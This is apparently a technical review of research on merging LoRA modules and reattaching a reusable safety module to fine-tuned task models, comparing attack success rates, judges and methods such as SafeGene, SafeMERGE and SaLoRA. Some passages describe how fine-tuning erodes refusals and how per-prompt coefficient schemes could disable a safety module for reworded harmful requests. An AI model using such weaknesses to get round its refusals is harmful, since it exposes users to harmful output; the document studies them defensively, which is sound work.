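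So and colleagues compared gradient fitting with CMA-ES on the same 74 ratios, using the same training questions and the same reward for correct, short answers. Gradient fitting reached 76.5% with an average of 7,930 tokens per answer, and CMA-ES reached 70.1% with 8,413. CMA-ES gets only one overall score for each setting it tries, so it needs many scores to estimate which ratios mattered, while a gradient shows the effect of each ratio directly. CMA-ES tried only 600 settings, six at a time, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. With only two coefficients to fit, the company could simply try a grid of values.

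Gradient fitting took about 42 hours on eight H200 chips to set 74 coefficients, with the blended model writing 512 answers at each of 750 steps. Most of that compute went to generating and scoring long answers, so fitting to a fixed set of written answers would take much less.

This made the answers shorter. The original reasoning model scored 76.0% with 10,856 tokens. A blend with a fixed ratio of 0.8 and no fitting used 9,272 tokens and scored 76.5%, the same as GRIP. GRIP's half-point gain in accuracy over the reasoning model comes entirely from two extra correct answers on a 30-question mathematics test. Without that test, GRIP averages about one point less than the reasoning model. Before fitting any coefficients, the company should try a few fixed ones to see how much room for improvement they leave.

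### Which values to allow

A developer can also restrict the coefficients, commonly by requiring them to be positive and add up to 1. This works for choosing between alternatives but poorly for adding a safety module, because the contract module could run at close to full strength only if the safety module's coefficient were close to zero. The company wants both modules at close to full strength, so it should let their coefficients vary independently.

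Negative coefficients let the fitting subtract a harmful module. They also make the result harder to interpret, because the model then contains the opposite of what the module's developer trained, which nobody has tested. Liu and colleagues compromised by allowing positive values freely but shrinking negative ones, which helped modestly. Limiting the size of the coefficients can also help. When Huang and colleagues removed LoraHub's limit of 1.5, its average fell from 34.7 to 33.5, mostly because of three tasks.

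A penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is supposed to push the coefficients of unhelpful modules to zero, which would leave fewer modules to investigate when something goes wrong. But a search that samples from a continuous range almost never produces a coefficient of exactly zero, so the developer has to remove modules with small coefficients by hand and test the model again. The penalty also does not account for the size of the modules. Among the modules that Aharon and colleagues accepted, a coefficient of 0.1 on the mathematics module changes the weights about as much as a coefficient of 1 on the code module, yet the penalty on the code module would be ten times as large. Multiplying each coefficient by its module's norm before applying the penalty would correct this.

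### Setting coefficients by task similarity

All of these methods need examples with correct answers, or at least a way to score answers. Two papers from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence do without them. Jin, Shu and colleagues, in *Beyond Adapter Retrieval*, represent each task by a single vector z, the average of the base model's internal representations of that task's inputs. For a new task, they find the existing tasks with the nearest vectors and choose weights that minimise

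‖z_new − Σ wᵢzᵢ‖² + λ Σ|wᵢ|, with Σ wᵢ = 1

The weights wᵢ then become the coefficients for those tasks' modules. The penalty is meant to leave only a few modules in use. The procedure took under three minutes per task, compared with about 30 minutes to train a LoRA on eight H100 chips.

The method assumes that if a mixture of tasks resembles the new task's inputs, the same mixture of modules will produce the right outputs. That is plausible when the tasks are variants of one job. Jin and colleagues tested the method on outlining organs in medical scans from different sources, where it beat a plain average of the modules on all ten datasets. On one prostate dataset it scored 79.1%, compared with 64.6% for the average and 92.7% for a module trained on that dataset. When they used Llama-3.1-8B to write conclusions for radiology reports, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. By one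 common measure of overlap with the reference text, the method came first on two of four report types, and a version without the penalty came first on the other two.

The assumption fails when two tasks share inputs but need different outputs. A module that summarises contracts and a module that translates them would have the same vector. A safety module has a similar problem, because the company needs it on every task, including those whose inputs look nothing like its training prompts.

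Jin and colleagues also claim that their weights are interpretable, because only a small subset of modules contributes and a developer can trace which source tasks influence the result. Their own weights do not support this well. The five weights for the prostate dataset mentioned above were −0.49, 0.47, 0.06, −0.03 and 0.99, so none is zero and one module is subtracted at about half strength.

This follows from the formula. Because the weights must add up to 1, the sum of their absolute values is always 1 plus twice the total size of the negative weights. The penalty therefore discourages negative weights but does not reduce the number of positive ones. For the abdominal scan reports, the weights without the penalty were all positive (0.80, 0.18 and 0.02), so the penalty should have changed nothing. The published weights with the penalty are 0.82, 0.18 and 0.00. This small difference must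 come from something other than the formula as written, perhaps the software used to solve it.

Even if the weights were truly sparse, they would only identify which modules are present, not which ones matter. Jin and colleagues don't report removing any module to test this.

### Coefficients that change with each query

In *qa-FLoRA*, Shukla, Sriram and colleagues (2026) calculate new coefficients for every prompt, without examples or training. They run the prompt through the base model, then through the base model with one module attached at a time. At every layer, they convert the internal vector for the prompt's last token into probabilities for the next word. They then measure how far each module has moved those probabilities from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A module's coefficient at that layer is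 its divergence divided by the sum of all the modules' divergences.

Shukla and colleagues tested pairs of modules on nine tasks. One module in each pair was trained on Chinese, Russian or Spanish, and the other on mathematics, coding or medicine. LoRAFlow, in the table below, trains a small network on labelled examples to choose the coefficients. The researchers supplied 200 or 280 labelled examples per task for both LoRAFlow and LoraHub.

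| Method | Labelled examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coefficients at 0.5 | No | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| qa-FLoRA | No | 25.8 | 44.2 |
| LoraHub | Yes | 26.4 | not reported |
| LoRAFlow | Yes | 30.9 | 46.1 |

Shukla and colleagues' method comes within two points of LoRAFlow on Llama-3-8B without any labelled data, which is a good result. Most of the gain over equal coefficients comes from mathematics, where the average rose from 45.1 to 58.3. Coding rose by 2.9 points and medicine by 0.9. Shukla and colleagues observe that their method tends to favour the subject module on mathematics questions, but they don't compare it with the mathematics module alone, which might have produced much of the same gain.

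The method measures how much a module changes the model's predictions, not whether it improves them, so a defective module that scrambles the predictions would receive a large coefficient. A worse problem for the company is that the method could switch the safety module off on the prompts that need it. Suppose a user sends a harmful prompt that the base model would refuse. The safety module also makes refusal likely, so it barely changes the probabilities and receives a coefficient near zero. If the contract module has weakened the model's refusals, it changes the probabilities a lot and receives nearly all the weight. Shukla and colleagues did not test safety modules, so this is a prediction from the formula. The company could avoid the problem by fixing the safety module's coefficient and letting only the task modules' coefficients vary.

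The calculation adds about 192 milliseconds per module to each query on an older V100 chip. This is tolerable for two modules, but thirty would add nearly six seconds unless the company ran them in parallel. Fixed coefficients add no delay, because the company can merge the modules into the weights once.

Coefficients that change with each prompt also make behaviour harder to trace. When the coefficients are fixed, every user gets the same combined model, and the company can record it as one list of numbers. qa-FLoRA produces 64 coefficients for each prompt if there are two modules and 32 layers, and the company has to store them all to reconstruct what happened. A safety test covers only the combinations that its own prompts produce. Someone who rewords a harmful request also changes the combined model, and may reach a combination that the company has never tested.

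## Whether a fitted combination uses what the modules learned

A fitted combination that beats the base model may not be using what its modules learned, because the examples used for fitting also carry information. For instance, fitting 6,720 coefficients for 30 modules could be enough to teach the model to answer with a single letter, whatever the modules contain. If the contents of the modules don't matter, the company has no reason to keep a library of them and could train a small new LoRA for each job.

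### Public modules compared with a new LoRA

Liu and colleagues' experiment with public LoRAs tests both claims. Their pool held 958 LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their 62 tasks ranged from school mathematics to sorting tweets by topic. For each task, they trained a target-task LoRA on the same 100 examples they used for fitting, then tested most methods with and without this LoRA in the pool.

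| Method | Public modules only | Target-task LoRA added to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7% | |
| Target-task LoRA alone | | 65.7% |
| Plain average of 30 modules | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| π-Tuning | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' own method | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| The same method with random modules | | 67.2% |

All the methods that fit coefficients beat the base model by 10 to 20 points. But the target-task LoRA alone scored 65.7%, slightly more than any combination of frozen public modules. Adding that LoRA to the pool raised Liu and colleagues' method to 67.5%, 1.8 points more than the LoRA alone.

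π-Tuning is the only method that beat the target-task LoRA without having it in the pool, and it does not keep its modules frozen. It adds an untrained LoRA to modules from similar tasks and trains all of them together with the coefficients. Liu and colleagues suspect that this extra LoRA does the same job as a target-task LoRA, which would explain why adding one made no difference.

The AdaMerging row also differs from the published method. *AdaMerging* (2023) fits coefficients without correct answers, by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs:

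H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives each possible answer. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer, so the method favours confident predictions. The original experiments merged models for eight tasks and tested the result on the same eight, so every model was relevant. Liu and colleagues used labelled examples instead of entropy and tested on a new task, which is a harder test of reuse.

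When coefficients were also fitted to each of the 958 modules separately, some modules improved on the base model by more than a relative 5% on several tasks. Few did meaningfully better than the target-task LoRA, and for some tasks no module helped much.

### Replacing the modules with random numbers

To find out what the public modules contributed, Liu and colleagues filled the A and B matrices of every module except the target-task LoRA with random numbers of the same typical size as the originals, then fitted the coefficients again. The average was 67.2%, compared with 67.5% for the real modules, so the random modules reproduced 1.5 of the 1.8 points gained over the target-task LoRA. The remaining 0.3-point difference is too small to credit to what the public modules had learned, especially as the published averages have no margins of error.

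This result applies only when the target-task LoRA is in the pool. Random and public modules then performed about equally well in pools of 5, 10, 20 and 30. Without the target-task LoRA, modules that Liu and colleagues had picked for their scores on the task's examples clearly did better than modules drawn at random from the 958, which suggests that the contents of public modules can matter. Adding the target-task LoRA almost eliminated that advantage.

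Careful selection also seems to help less when there are more coefficients. AdaMerging used 30 randomly chosen modules and Liu and colleagues' method used the 30 with the best scores, yet both averaged 65.2% without the target-task LoRA. In a smaller comparison on 20 tasks, with one coefficient per matrix, the best-scoring modules beat the base model by 16.7 points and randomly chosen ones by 16.1. The gap was wider with fewer coefficients. This is plausibly because thousands of coefficients are enough to build a useful change from almost any set of updates, whereas 30 can only adjust the strength of modules that are already useful.

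The reason random modules help at all is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that the modules act as a form of regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They tried standard kinds of regularisation while training the target-task LoRA, including dropout (switching off random parts of it), weight decay (shrinking its weights) and smaller batches. The best of these runs reached 65.9%, so ordinary regularisation does not reproduce the effect.

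Another possibility is that the second round of fitting is just more training. The random updates provide thousands of extra directions in which to change the model, and the fitting readjusts the strength of the target-task LoRA in every matrix. The paper does not include a run that refits the target-task LoRA's coefficients with no other modules in the pool. That run would show whether the random modules contribute anything.

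The fitted coefficients are little help in identifying useful public modules. In pools of 20 that included the target-task LoRA, it received a much larger share of the coefficient total than any other module. When the pool did not include it, the public module that scored best on the task received about the same share as each of the other 19.

### When related modules do help

The same paper also has evidence that reuse can work. Liu and colleagues replaced the public modules with their own 62 LoRAs, one for each target task. For each task, they combined its own LoRA with those from the other 61 tasks that scored best on its examples. These in-house modules consistently did better than the public ones, and larger pools helped slightly more.

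In-house modules are closer to the target task than public ones, and Liu and colleagues trained them all with the same settings. A second experiment helps to separate these two possible explanations for the gain. The team kept the pool at ten modules but left out the 5, 10, 15 or 20 best-scoring modules from other tasks. The gain shrank with each step, until the combination did about as well as one with random modules. The remaining in-house modules had also been trained with the same settings, so consistent training was not enough to produce the gain.

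The relevant modules were probably trained on tasks very similar to the target task. The 62 tasks include the easy and hard halves of one science test, two sets of mathematics problems, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another in six languages. A module trained on the German version of that last test can help a great deal with the Spanish version. The company might see a similar benefit if it had a module for summarising leases and needed one for employment contracts. A module for database queries would probably help much less.

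*π-Tuning* (2023) reports an earlier control that supports the same conclusion. Performance fell when the researchers added trainable parameters without initializing them from modules for similar tasks. What the modules had learned mattered in that setting, but the method had chosen them for their similarity to the target task.

### A second model and fewer examples

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 1,956 public LoRAs. They also repeated it with ten examples per task instead of 100. In the table, "added" means the target-task LoRA was in the pool.

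| Method | Qwen3-4B, 100 examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.8% | 57.8% as printed |
| Target-task LoRA alone | 66.8% | 54.6% |
| LoraHub, public modules only | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| LoraHub, added | 63.6% | 58.7% |
| AdaMerging, public modules only | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| AdaMerging, added | 63.9% | 55.7% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, public modules only | 65.7% | 57.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, added | 68.1% | 56.6% |

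The main finding held on Qwen. With the target-task LoRA in the pool, random modules again nearly matched the best-scoring public ones, and Liu and colleagues' method beat the target-task LoRA by only 1.3 points. LoraHub and AdaMerging did worse than the target-task LoRA alone, even when it was in their pool.

π-Tuning fell to about 25% on Qwen, far below the base model. Liu and colleagues did not have the public modules' training data, so they had to estimate task similarity from the weights. Their estimate favoured modules that change the model a lot, with norms averaging more than twice those of the other selections. They suspect that these large updates interfered with one another more severely.

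With ten examples, the public modules contributed something, since they did better than random modules. Liu and colleagues' method scored 57.8% with public modules alone, compared with 54.6% for the target-task LoRA. This makes sense because ten examples are too few to train a good LoRA, so existing knowledge can help more. The best score, 58.7%, came from LoraHub with the target-task LoRA in the pool. LoraHub fits only 30 coefficients, so it is less able to overfit.

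However, the base model's score of 57.8% in the ten-example column is probably a mistake. The base model uses no examples, so its average should still be 46.7%, as in the main experiment. The 57.8% matches Qwen's figure and may have been copied from there. All the listed combinations beat 46.7%, but only one beat 57.8%. The error doesn't affect the comparison between public modules and the target-task LoRA.

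### Questions that need two modules at once

A company may also hope that two modules together can do something that neither can do alone. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, tested this with two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. Suppose one module has learned who is married to whom and another has learned where people live. Working out where a certain person's spouse lives would require a fact from each module.

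An earlier version of the paper, *Position* (2025), gives results for six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One module learned the first kind of fact and the other learned the second. The researchers combined them using Arrow, which chooses modules for each piece of text at every layer based on the modules' weights. They then added "bridge" examples to the training sets. These used invented names and places, so they did not contain the answers to the test questions. Some were worked solutions with the first step written out before the second.

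| Bridge examples added to the training sets | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 8.8% |
| Both kinds of fact and two-hop answers, without the working | 1% to 11.8% |
| Both kinds of fact and worked solutions, first module only | 8.8% to 12.7% |
| Both kinds of fact and worked solutions, second module only | 10.8% to 35.3% |
| Worked solutions alone, both modules | 40.2% to 87.3% |
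| Both kinds of fact and worked solutions, both modules | 73.5% to 95.1% |

The worked solutions made most of the difference, and both modules needed them. The solutions did not have to match the test exactly, since those for other pairs of relations still produced between 43.1% and 92.2%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reuse depends more on shallow pattern matching than on logically combining knowledge. A slightly more favourable reading is that the model may use facts from both modules. Once it has written down the spouse's name, the second step is an ordinary question about one fact, which the other module may be able to answer. This would work only because both modules had learned the same way of setting out a solution. Some of the facts may also have come from the base model, since the method worked much better when the test questions used real names and places than when they used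 invented ones.

Nobody can add worked solutions to a frozen module, so the company would have to know which combinations it wanted before training the modules, or else retrain them.

*Position* also reports a test on mathematics. The researchers trained one module on school problems and another on versions with one extra clause, then tested the pair on problems with two extra clauses. Averaging the modules raised a small general-purpose model's score from 5% to 10% but cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 68% to 34%. The researchers suspect that the modules, trained on solutions in ordinary language, suppressed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to solve problems with code. Retraining the modules on solutions in code helped somewhat, but only one of eight combinations beat its base model under the new prompt, by 20% to 18%.

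These experiments combined modules with equal weights or Arrow, without fitting on examples. A developer who fitted the coefficients could at least have reduced those of the harmful modules. The results are therefore stronger evidence against combining modules without data than against fitted combinations.

### Tasks that split into two known skills

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) give the strongest evidence for combining skills. They used GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model had to write a short program for each problem, which a computer then ran to get the answer. They trained one module on mathematics and another on code, both for the original Llama-7B, and combined them as a product sum with a separate pair of coefficients for each layer. They fitted these coefficients on a small sample of the two modules' own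 training data and no GSM-Hard problems.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM-Hard |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91% |
| Code module | 8.04% |
| Mathematics module | 14.18% |
| One LoRA trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Both modules with fitted coefficients | 21.11% |

If the two modules' separate gains added up, the combined model would score 16.3%. It scored almost five points more, so the modules interact positively. It also beat a single LoRA trained on both datasets at twice the rank, which is a strong comparison. It's hard to argue here that the modules' contents were irrelevant, although a run with random modules would still have been useful.

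Prabhakar and colleagues go further and claim that the combined model solved at least 5% of the problems that neither module could solve alone. This relies on their assumption that each module still solves every problem the base model solves. Without that assumption, the two modules could between them solve up to 22.2% of the problems (14.18% plus 8.04%), which is more than the combined model solved. Checking the answers problem by problem would settle this.

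The benefit was less consistent on the other tasks. With unfamiliar prompt formats, the results depended on which two formats the modules had learned, and every merging method performed poorly with one pair. With three formats, training one LoRA on all the data beat every merging method. *Position* objects that GSM-Hard mostly changes the numbers in familiar problems and keeps their structure, and that the developer has to know in advance which skills a task needs. The company knows it wants contract summaries and refusals, so the second objection matters less for it than for someone searching a public repository.

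### Better merging formulas do not answer the question

Researchers often compare one way of merging modules with another, but even a very careful comparison may not show whether the modules' knowledge matters. In *SCALE-LoRA*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used FLAN-T5-large, 97 LoRAs and the same 27 Big-Bench Hard tasks as LoraHub, with five examples per task. They started from a method that finds relevant modules and adds them as a weighted sum, then changed only the formula for adding them, keeping the same modules and coefficients.

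Their formula deals with updates that overlap. In each block of the model, it takes the modules in order of weighted size and removes from each one whatever points in the same direction as those before it. It adds up what is left and rescales the total to the size of the ordinary sum. The final update is a blend:

o = (1 − γ)ℓ + γr

Here ℓ is the ordinary weighted sum, r is the rescaled sum without the overlaps, and γ sets the balance between them.

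LoraHub scored 34.0, the ordinary weighted sum 35.6 and the new formula 36.4. Out of 6,376 answers, the new formula corrected 246 that the ordinary sum got wrong, but got 207 wrong that the ordinary sum got right. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement, −0.69 to 2.16 points, includes zero. A version that combines answers from three merged models scored 36.9, and the interval for its improvement just excludes zero, but it takes three times as much compute to run.

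Zhou and Zhang do not report results for a LoRA trained on the target task or for random modules. On the same 27 tasks, a new LoRA trained on five examples scored 37.7 in Huang and colleagues' paper. The two papers used different examples and procedures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But LoraHub scored about the same in both (34.7 and 34.0), which suggests that a new LoRA might have matched or beaten all of these merging formulas.

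### Two comparisons to make before crediting reuse

Before crediting its modules with a gain, the company should compare the fitted combination with two alternatives. It should train a target-task LoRA on the examples it would otherwise use for fitting, to see whether reuse is worthwhile. It should also fit the same combination with random modules, to see whether the contents of the real ones matter. All three versions need the same examples and the same held-out test, and the company should repeat each with several samples of examples and random seeds. If the final pool will include a target-task LoRA, the random version must include it too.

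The results can differ, as they did for Liu and colleagues' own method, which beat the target-task LoRA but barely beat random modules.

The company should also rescale each random module's update, BA, to the norm of the real module's update. Liu and colleagues matched the spread of the numbers in A and B separately, which does not guarantee that BA has the same norm.

These studies all measured task accuracy, so they do not show whether refusals transfer. A safety module might do better than the public modules did, because its developers trained it for the behaviour the company wants. The equivalent of a target-task LoRA would be a new safety LoRA trained on the same safety examples. A random control module can lower the attack success rate simply by making the model incoherent, so the company would have to check the false refusal rate and the quality of the answers before concluding that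 it worked as well as the real module.

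## Building a safety module and attaching it to a new task model

SafeGene comes closest to what the company wants to do. Wang and colleagues built one safety module for each of five base models, then attached each module to four task models made from the same base. They trained each one once, chose which of its layers to keep, and refitted only the coefficients for each task model.

### Training the module on a weakened model

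A base model that already refuses most harmful prompts gives a safety module little to correct. Wang and colleagues therefore made a weakened copy of each base model by fine-tuning it on 320 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They froze the copy, added a rank-64 LoRA to two attention matrices in every layer, and trained the LoRA to make the copy safe again. The training minimised

CE_harmful + KL_harmful + 0.5 CE_benign

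CE_harmful is the error in reproducing safe, pre-written answers to harmful prompts. KL_harmful is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's word probabilities and the original model's on those prompts. CE_benign is the error on harmless examples, and including it discourages the LoRA from learning to refuse everything. The published formula also has a term for matching the two models' internal vectors, but Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of zero.

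The company could also use a simpler method, which is to train a LoRA on safety data alone and attach it as a patch. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes this and reports far fewer successful attacks with little loss of general ability. Wang and colleagues don't test whether using their weakened copy produces a better module than this simpler method.

### Choosing which layers to keep

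To score the layers, Wang and colleagues ran harmful and harmless text through the weakened copy with the whole module attached. At each layer ℓ they measured the length of the vector for every token and averaged it over the text. The score is

score_ℓ = max(0, h_ℓ − γb_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the average length of layer ℓ's vectors on harmful text, b_ℓ is their average length on harmless text, and γ sets how heavily to penalise a response to harmless text. A layer scores zero if h_ℓ is at most γb_ℓ. Wang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 70% of layers, or about 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

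The score is a rough measure because it uses the difference between two lengths instead of their ratio, and vectors usually get longer with depth. Suppose γ is 1, an early layer has average lengths of 10 and 9, and a late layer has 100 and 98. The late layer scores 2 and the early one 1, although the early layer's lengths differ by 11% and the late layer's by only 2%. The score also measures the layer's whole output, most of which doesn't come from the module.

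On Qwen2.5-7B, the layers with the best scores still gave a lower ASR than the same number of randomly chosen layers, with similar accuracy. Keeping 70% of the layers was also better than keeping all of them, but keeping fewer than 70% made the model less safe. Wang and colleagues ran these comparisons on BeaverTails prompts, which they also used in their main results, so the choice of 70% may make that model's results look slightly better than they should.

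The scoring never involves a task model, so the company could choose the layers once and keep the same set for every product.

### Fitting one coefficient per layer

The module is now fixed, and each layer ℓ that remains has one coefficient, c_ℓ, which starts at 1. For each task model, Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients on 64 harmful prompts with safe answers and 64 examples of the model's own task. They minimised

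CE + 0.1 Σ(c_ℓ − 1)² + 0.01 Σ|c_ℓ| + 0.5 L_benign

CE is the error on the safe answers, and L_benign is the error on the task examples. The squared term pulls each coefficient towards 1, the strength at which the module was trained. The absolute-value term pulls it towards 0, which would switch off that layer of the module.

It helps to work out where a coefficient would settle if the data had no effect. Call the weight on the squared term a and the weight on the absolute-value term b. For a positive coefficient, the slope of the two terms together is 2a(c − 1) + b. Setting this to zero gives

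c = 1 − b/(2a)

If the two weights are equal, the penalties alone would set the coefficient to 0.5, halving the module's strength. With the weights that Wang and colleagues used, they would set it to 0.95. They would reduce it to zero only if b were at least twice a, and here b is a tenth of a. With these weights, a layer stays near full strength unless the examples strongly favor a lower coefficient, although Wang and colleagues describe the two penalties as keeping useful layers and suppressing unnecessary ones.

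However, a strength of 1 has no special meaning for a task model. That strength repaired a copy damaged by 320 harmful examples, and a contract model may have lost much less safety.

### Results on five models

The base models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each one separately on four classification tasks: sorting news by topic (AG News), judging whether a film review is positive (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They measured ASR on BeaverTails and two other sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and DirectRefusal. They used Beaver-dam-7B, a moderation model trained on BeaverTails, as the judge.

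| Base model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR with the module | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.96% | 50.99% | 29.45% | 21.54 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.12% | 23.66% | 11.85% | 11.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.69% | 42.86% | 32.48% | 10.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.55% | 41.87% | 32.58% | 9.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.71% | 40.19% | 35.82% | 4.37 |
| Average | 32.21% | 39.91% | 28.44% | 11.48 |

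The module lowered the average ASR in all 20 task models, which is good evidence that a frozen safety module can work on models it was not trained on. But the averages combine two effects. On Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, the module repaired most of the damage from fine-tuning but did not make the models safer than they were originally. On GLM-4-9B, fine-tuning had done almost no damage, and the module still halved the ASR. It had evidently learned something from the safe answers in its training data that the original model lacked, so in that case SafeGene works more like extra safety training than repair.

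The results for Llama-3-8B were discouraging. On BeaverTails prompts, the module lowered the BoolQ model's ASR only from 35.60% to 35.26%, and the film-review model's from 49.45% to 47.89%. Llama improved most on AdvBench, where its ASR fell by an average of 6.25 points.

BeaverTails also supplied one of the three test sets, the judge's training data and the examples that weakened the copy, so the module might have learned to get safe ratings from this judge on this kind of prompt. The AdvBench results are a partial check on this. Averaged over all five models, ASR there fell from 34.42% to 24.31%, a slightly smaller drop than on the other two sets. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, the module recovered less than half of the safety lost on AdvBench, compared with all of it on BeaverTails.

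Attaching the module barely changed average task accuracy, which went from 90.06% to 90.12%. However, GLM-4-9B's accuracy on the news task rose by 5.92 points, while no other task model changed by more than 1.21 points. The other 19 models lost about 0.25 points on average. GLM-4-9B also scored over 99% on BoolQ, where task models built on the other base models scored between 80% and 89%, so its accuracy figures may contain an error. The average change is small with or without GLM-4-9B, but all four tasks need only a short label as an answer, so the results do not show whether the module would degrade longer outputs, such as a two-page contract summary.

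### How much the fitting adds

Wang and colleagues also attached the module to the four Qwen2.5-7B task models with every coefficient fixed at 1.

| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tasks | ASR on BeaverTails | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task models without the module | 49.58% | 90.78% |
| Module with all coefficients at 1 | 35.95% | 90.44% |
| Module with fitted coefficients | 34.58% | 90.99% |

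The module lowered the ASR by 13.6 points without any fitting, and fitting lowered it by another 1.4, about a tenth of the total reduction. Fitting also raised accuracy by about half a point, enough to undo the small loss from attaching the module. The improvement appeared on all four tasks, so it is probably real, but it is small enough that the company could attach the module at full strength and measure the result before collecting any examples.

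Fitting might matter more for Llama-3-8B, where the module worked badly, but Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only on Qwen2.5-7B. They also didn't compare the frozen module with a new safety LoRA trained for each task model on the same safety examples, so their results show that reuse works to some extent, but not that it works as well as retraining.

### How two judges disagreed

To check whether the results depended on the judge, Wang and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3.5-Flash, assess answers from Qwen2.5-7B. For each of the four tasks, they sampled 200 prompts from each of the three test sets, for 2,400 answers in total. The Beaver-dam column below is based on the full test sets.

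| Qwen2.5-7B | Beaver-dam-7B | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.69% | 56 answers (2.3%) |
| After fine-tuning | 42.86% | 80 answers (3.3%) |
| With the module | 32.48% | 11 answers (0.5%) |
| Reduction in points | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Relative reduction | 24% | 86% |

Both judges found that fine-tuning made the model less safe and that the module made it safer, but they differ widely on how much. With the module attached, a harmful prompt succeeds about one time in three according to Beaver-dam and one time in 200 according to Qwen3.5-Flash. The repaired model is about as safe as the original by Beaver-dam's figures and five times as safe by Qwen3.5-Flash's. Wang and colleagues treat the second judge's results as confirming the first's, but they confirm only the direction of the changes, not their size.

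A fixed rate of false alarms cannot explain the gap. If Qwen3.5-Flash were exactly right, Beaver-dam would have wrongly flagged about 41% of the task models' harmless answers without the module, but only 32% with it. Most of the 10-point improvement in Beaver-dam's figures would then come from fewer false alarms, not fewer harmful answers. It is equally possible that Qwen3.5-Flash missed many harmful answers. Wang and colleagues do not report having people label any of the answers, which would be the obvious way to find out.

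The judges may disagree partly because they assess different text. Qwen3.5-Flash is given only the model's answer and asked whether it includes harmful content, while Beaver-dam assesses the question and answer together. A task model trained to reply with a single word might answer "Yes" when someone asks whether a crime is a good idea. Beaver-dam could reasonably flag that exchange, but Qwen3.5-Flash would be given only a harmless word. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that short labels can distort safety scores for other models, and all of Wang and colleagues' task models learned to produce short labels.

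Beaver-dam also seems strict compared with other judges. Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 33.46% on AdvBench for Llama-3-8B before any fine-tuning. *SaLoRA* reports 1.4% for the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B on part of the same test set, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Differences in model version and generation settings may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

The company should therefore not tell a customer that its contract model has an ASR of 32% or 0.5% without naming the judge. Relative claims are not much more reliable, since the same module removed either a quarter or six-sevenths of the successful attacks, depending on the judge.

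### Three other ways to restore safety

Wang and colleagues compared SafeGene with three other methods. Safe LoRA changes the task module itself and needs no safety data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from a pair of models, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and the pretrained model behind it, and calculate for each matrix

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

V is the change that alignment made to the weights. Multiplying the task update ΔW by C keeps mainly the part that points in the same directions as that change. Hsu and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, they replace ΔW with CΔW. C is a fast approximation to a projection onto what they call a safe subspace. Doubling V would double C, so the method also changes the size of the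 task update. V contains everything the model learned during instruction tuning, not only safety.

SafeMERGE uses the same test to find suspicious layers but repairs them differently. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, train a separate safety LoRA on at most 2,500 examples and blend it into each layer that fails:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

The safety LoRA doesn't depend on the task, so it is also a reusable safety module. The main differences from SafeGene are that the blend weakens the task update in the affected layers and that α is the same for all of them. The best results came with α between 0.6 and 0.9.

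SaLoRA protects the model while the task module is being trained. For each matrix, it finds the 32 strongest directions in the output on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. If U is a matrix with these directions as its columns, the method multiplies the task update by

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product removes anything the task module would write in those 32 directions, so the module can't directly disturb them. *SaLoRA* calls C a safety module, but C adds no safe behaviour of its own. The company would have to retrain all three of its existing task models to use it.

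Wang and colleagues gave every method that uses safety data the same 3,000 examples and tested them all on the same tasks. The figures below are averages of the ASR on BeaverTails and DirectRefusal.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with no safety method | 47.46% | 54.75% |
| Safe LoRA | 40.63% | 52.23% |
| SafeMERGE | 37.75% | 42.01% |
| SaLoRA | 36.84% | 46.39%, printed as 41.18% |
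| SafeGene | 33.84% | 32.04% |

For the smaller model, the paper's printed SaLoRA average does not match the four task results above it, which average 46.39%. With the corrected average, SafeMERGE comes second, and SafeGene's lead over SaLoRA is larger than Wang and colleagues claim. Accuracy differed little between the methods.

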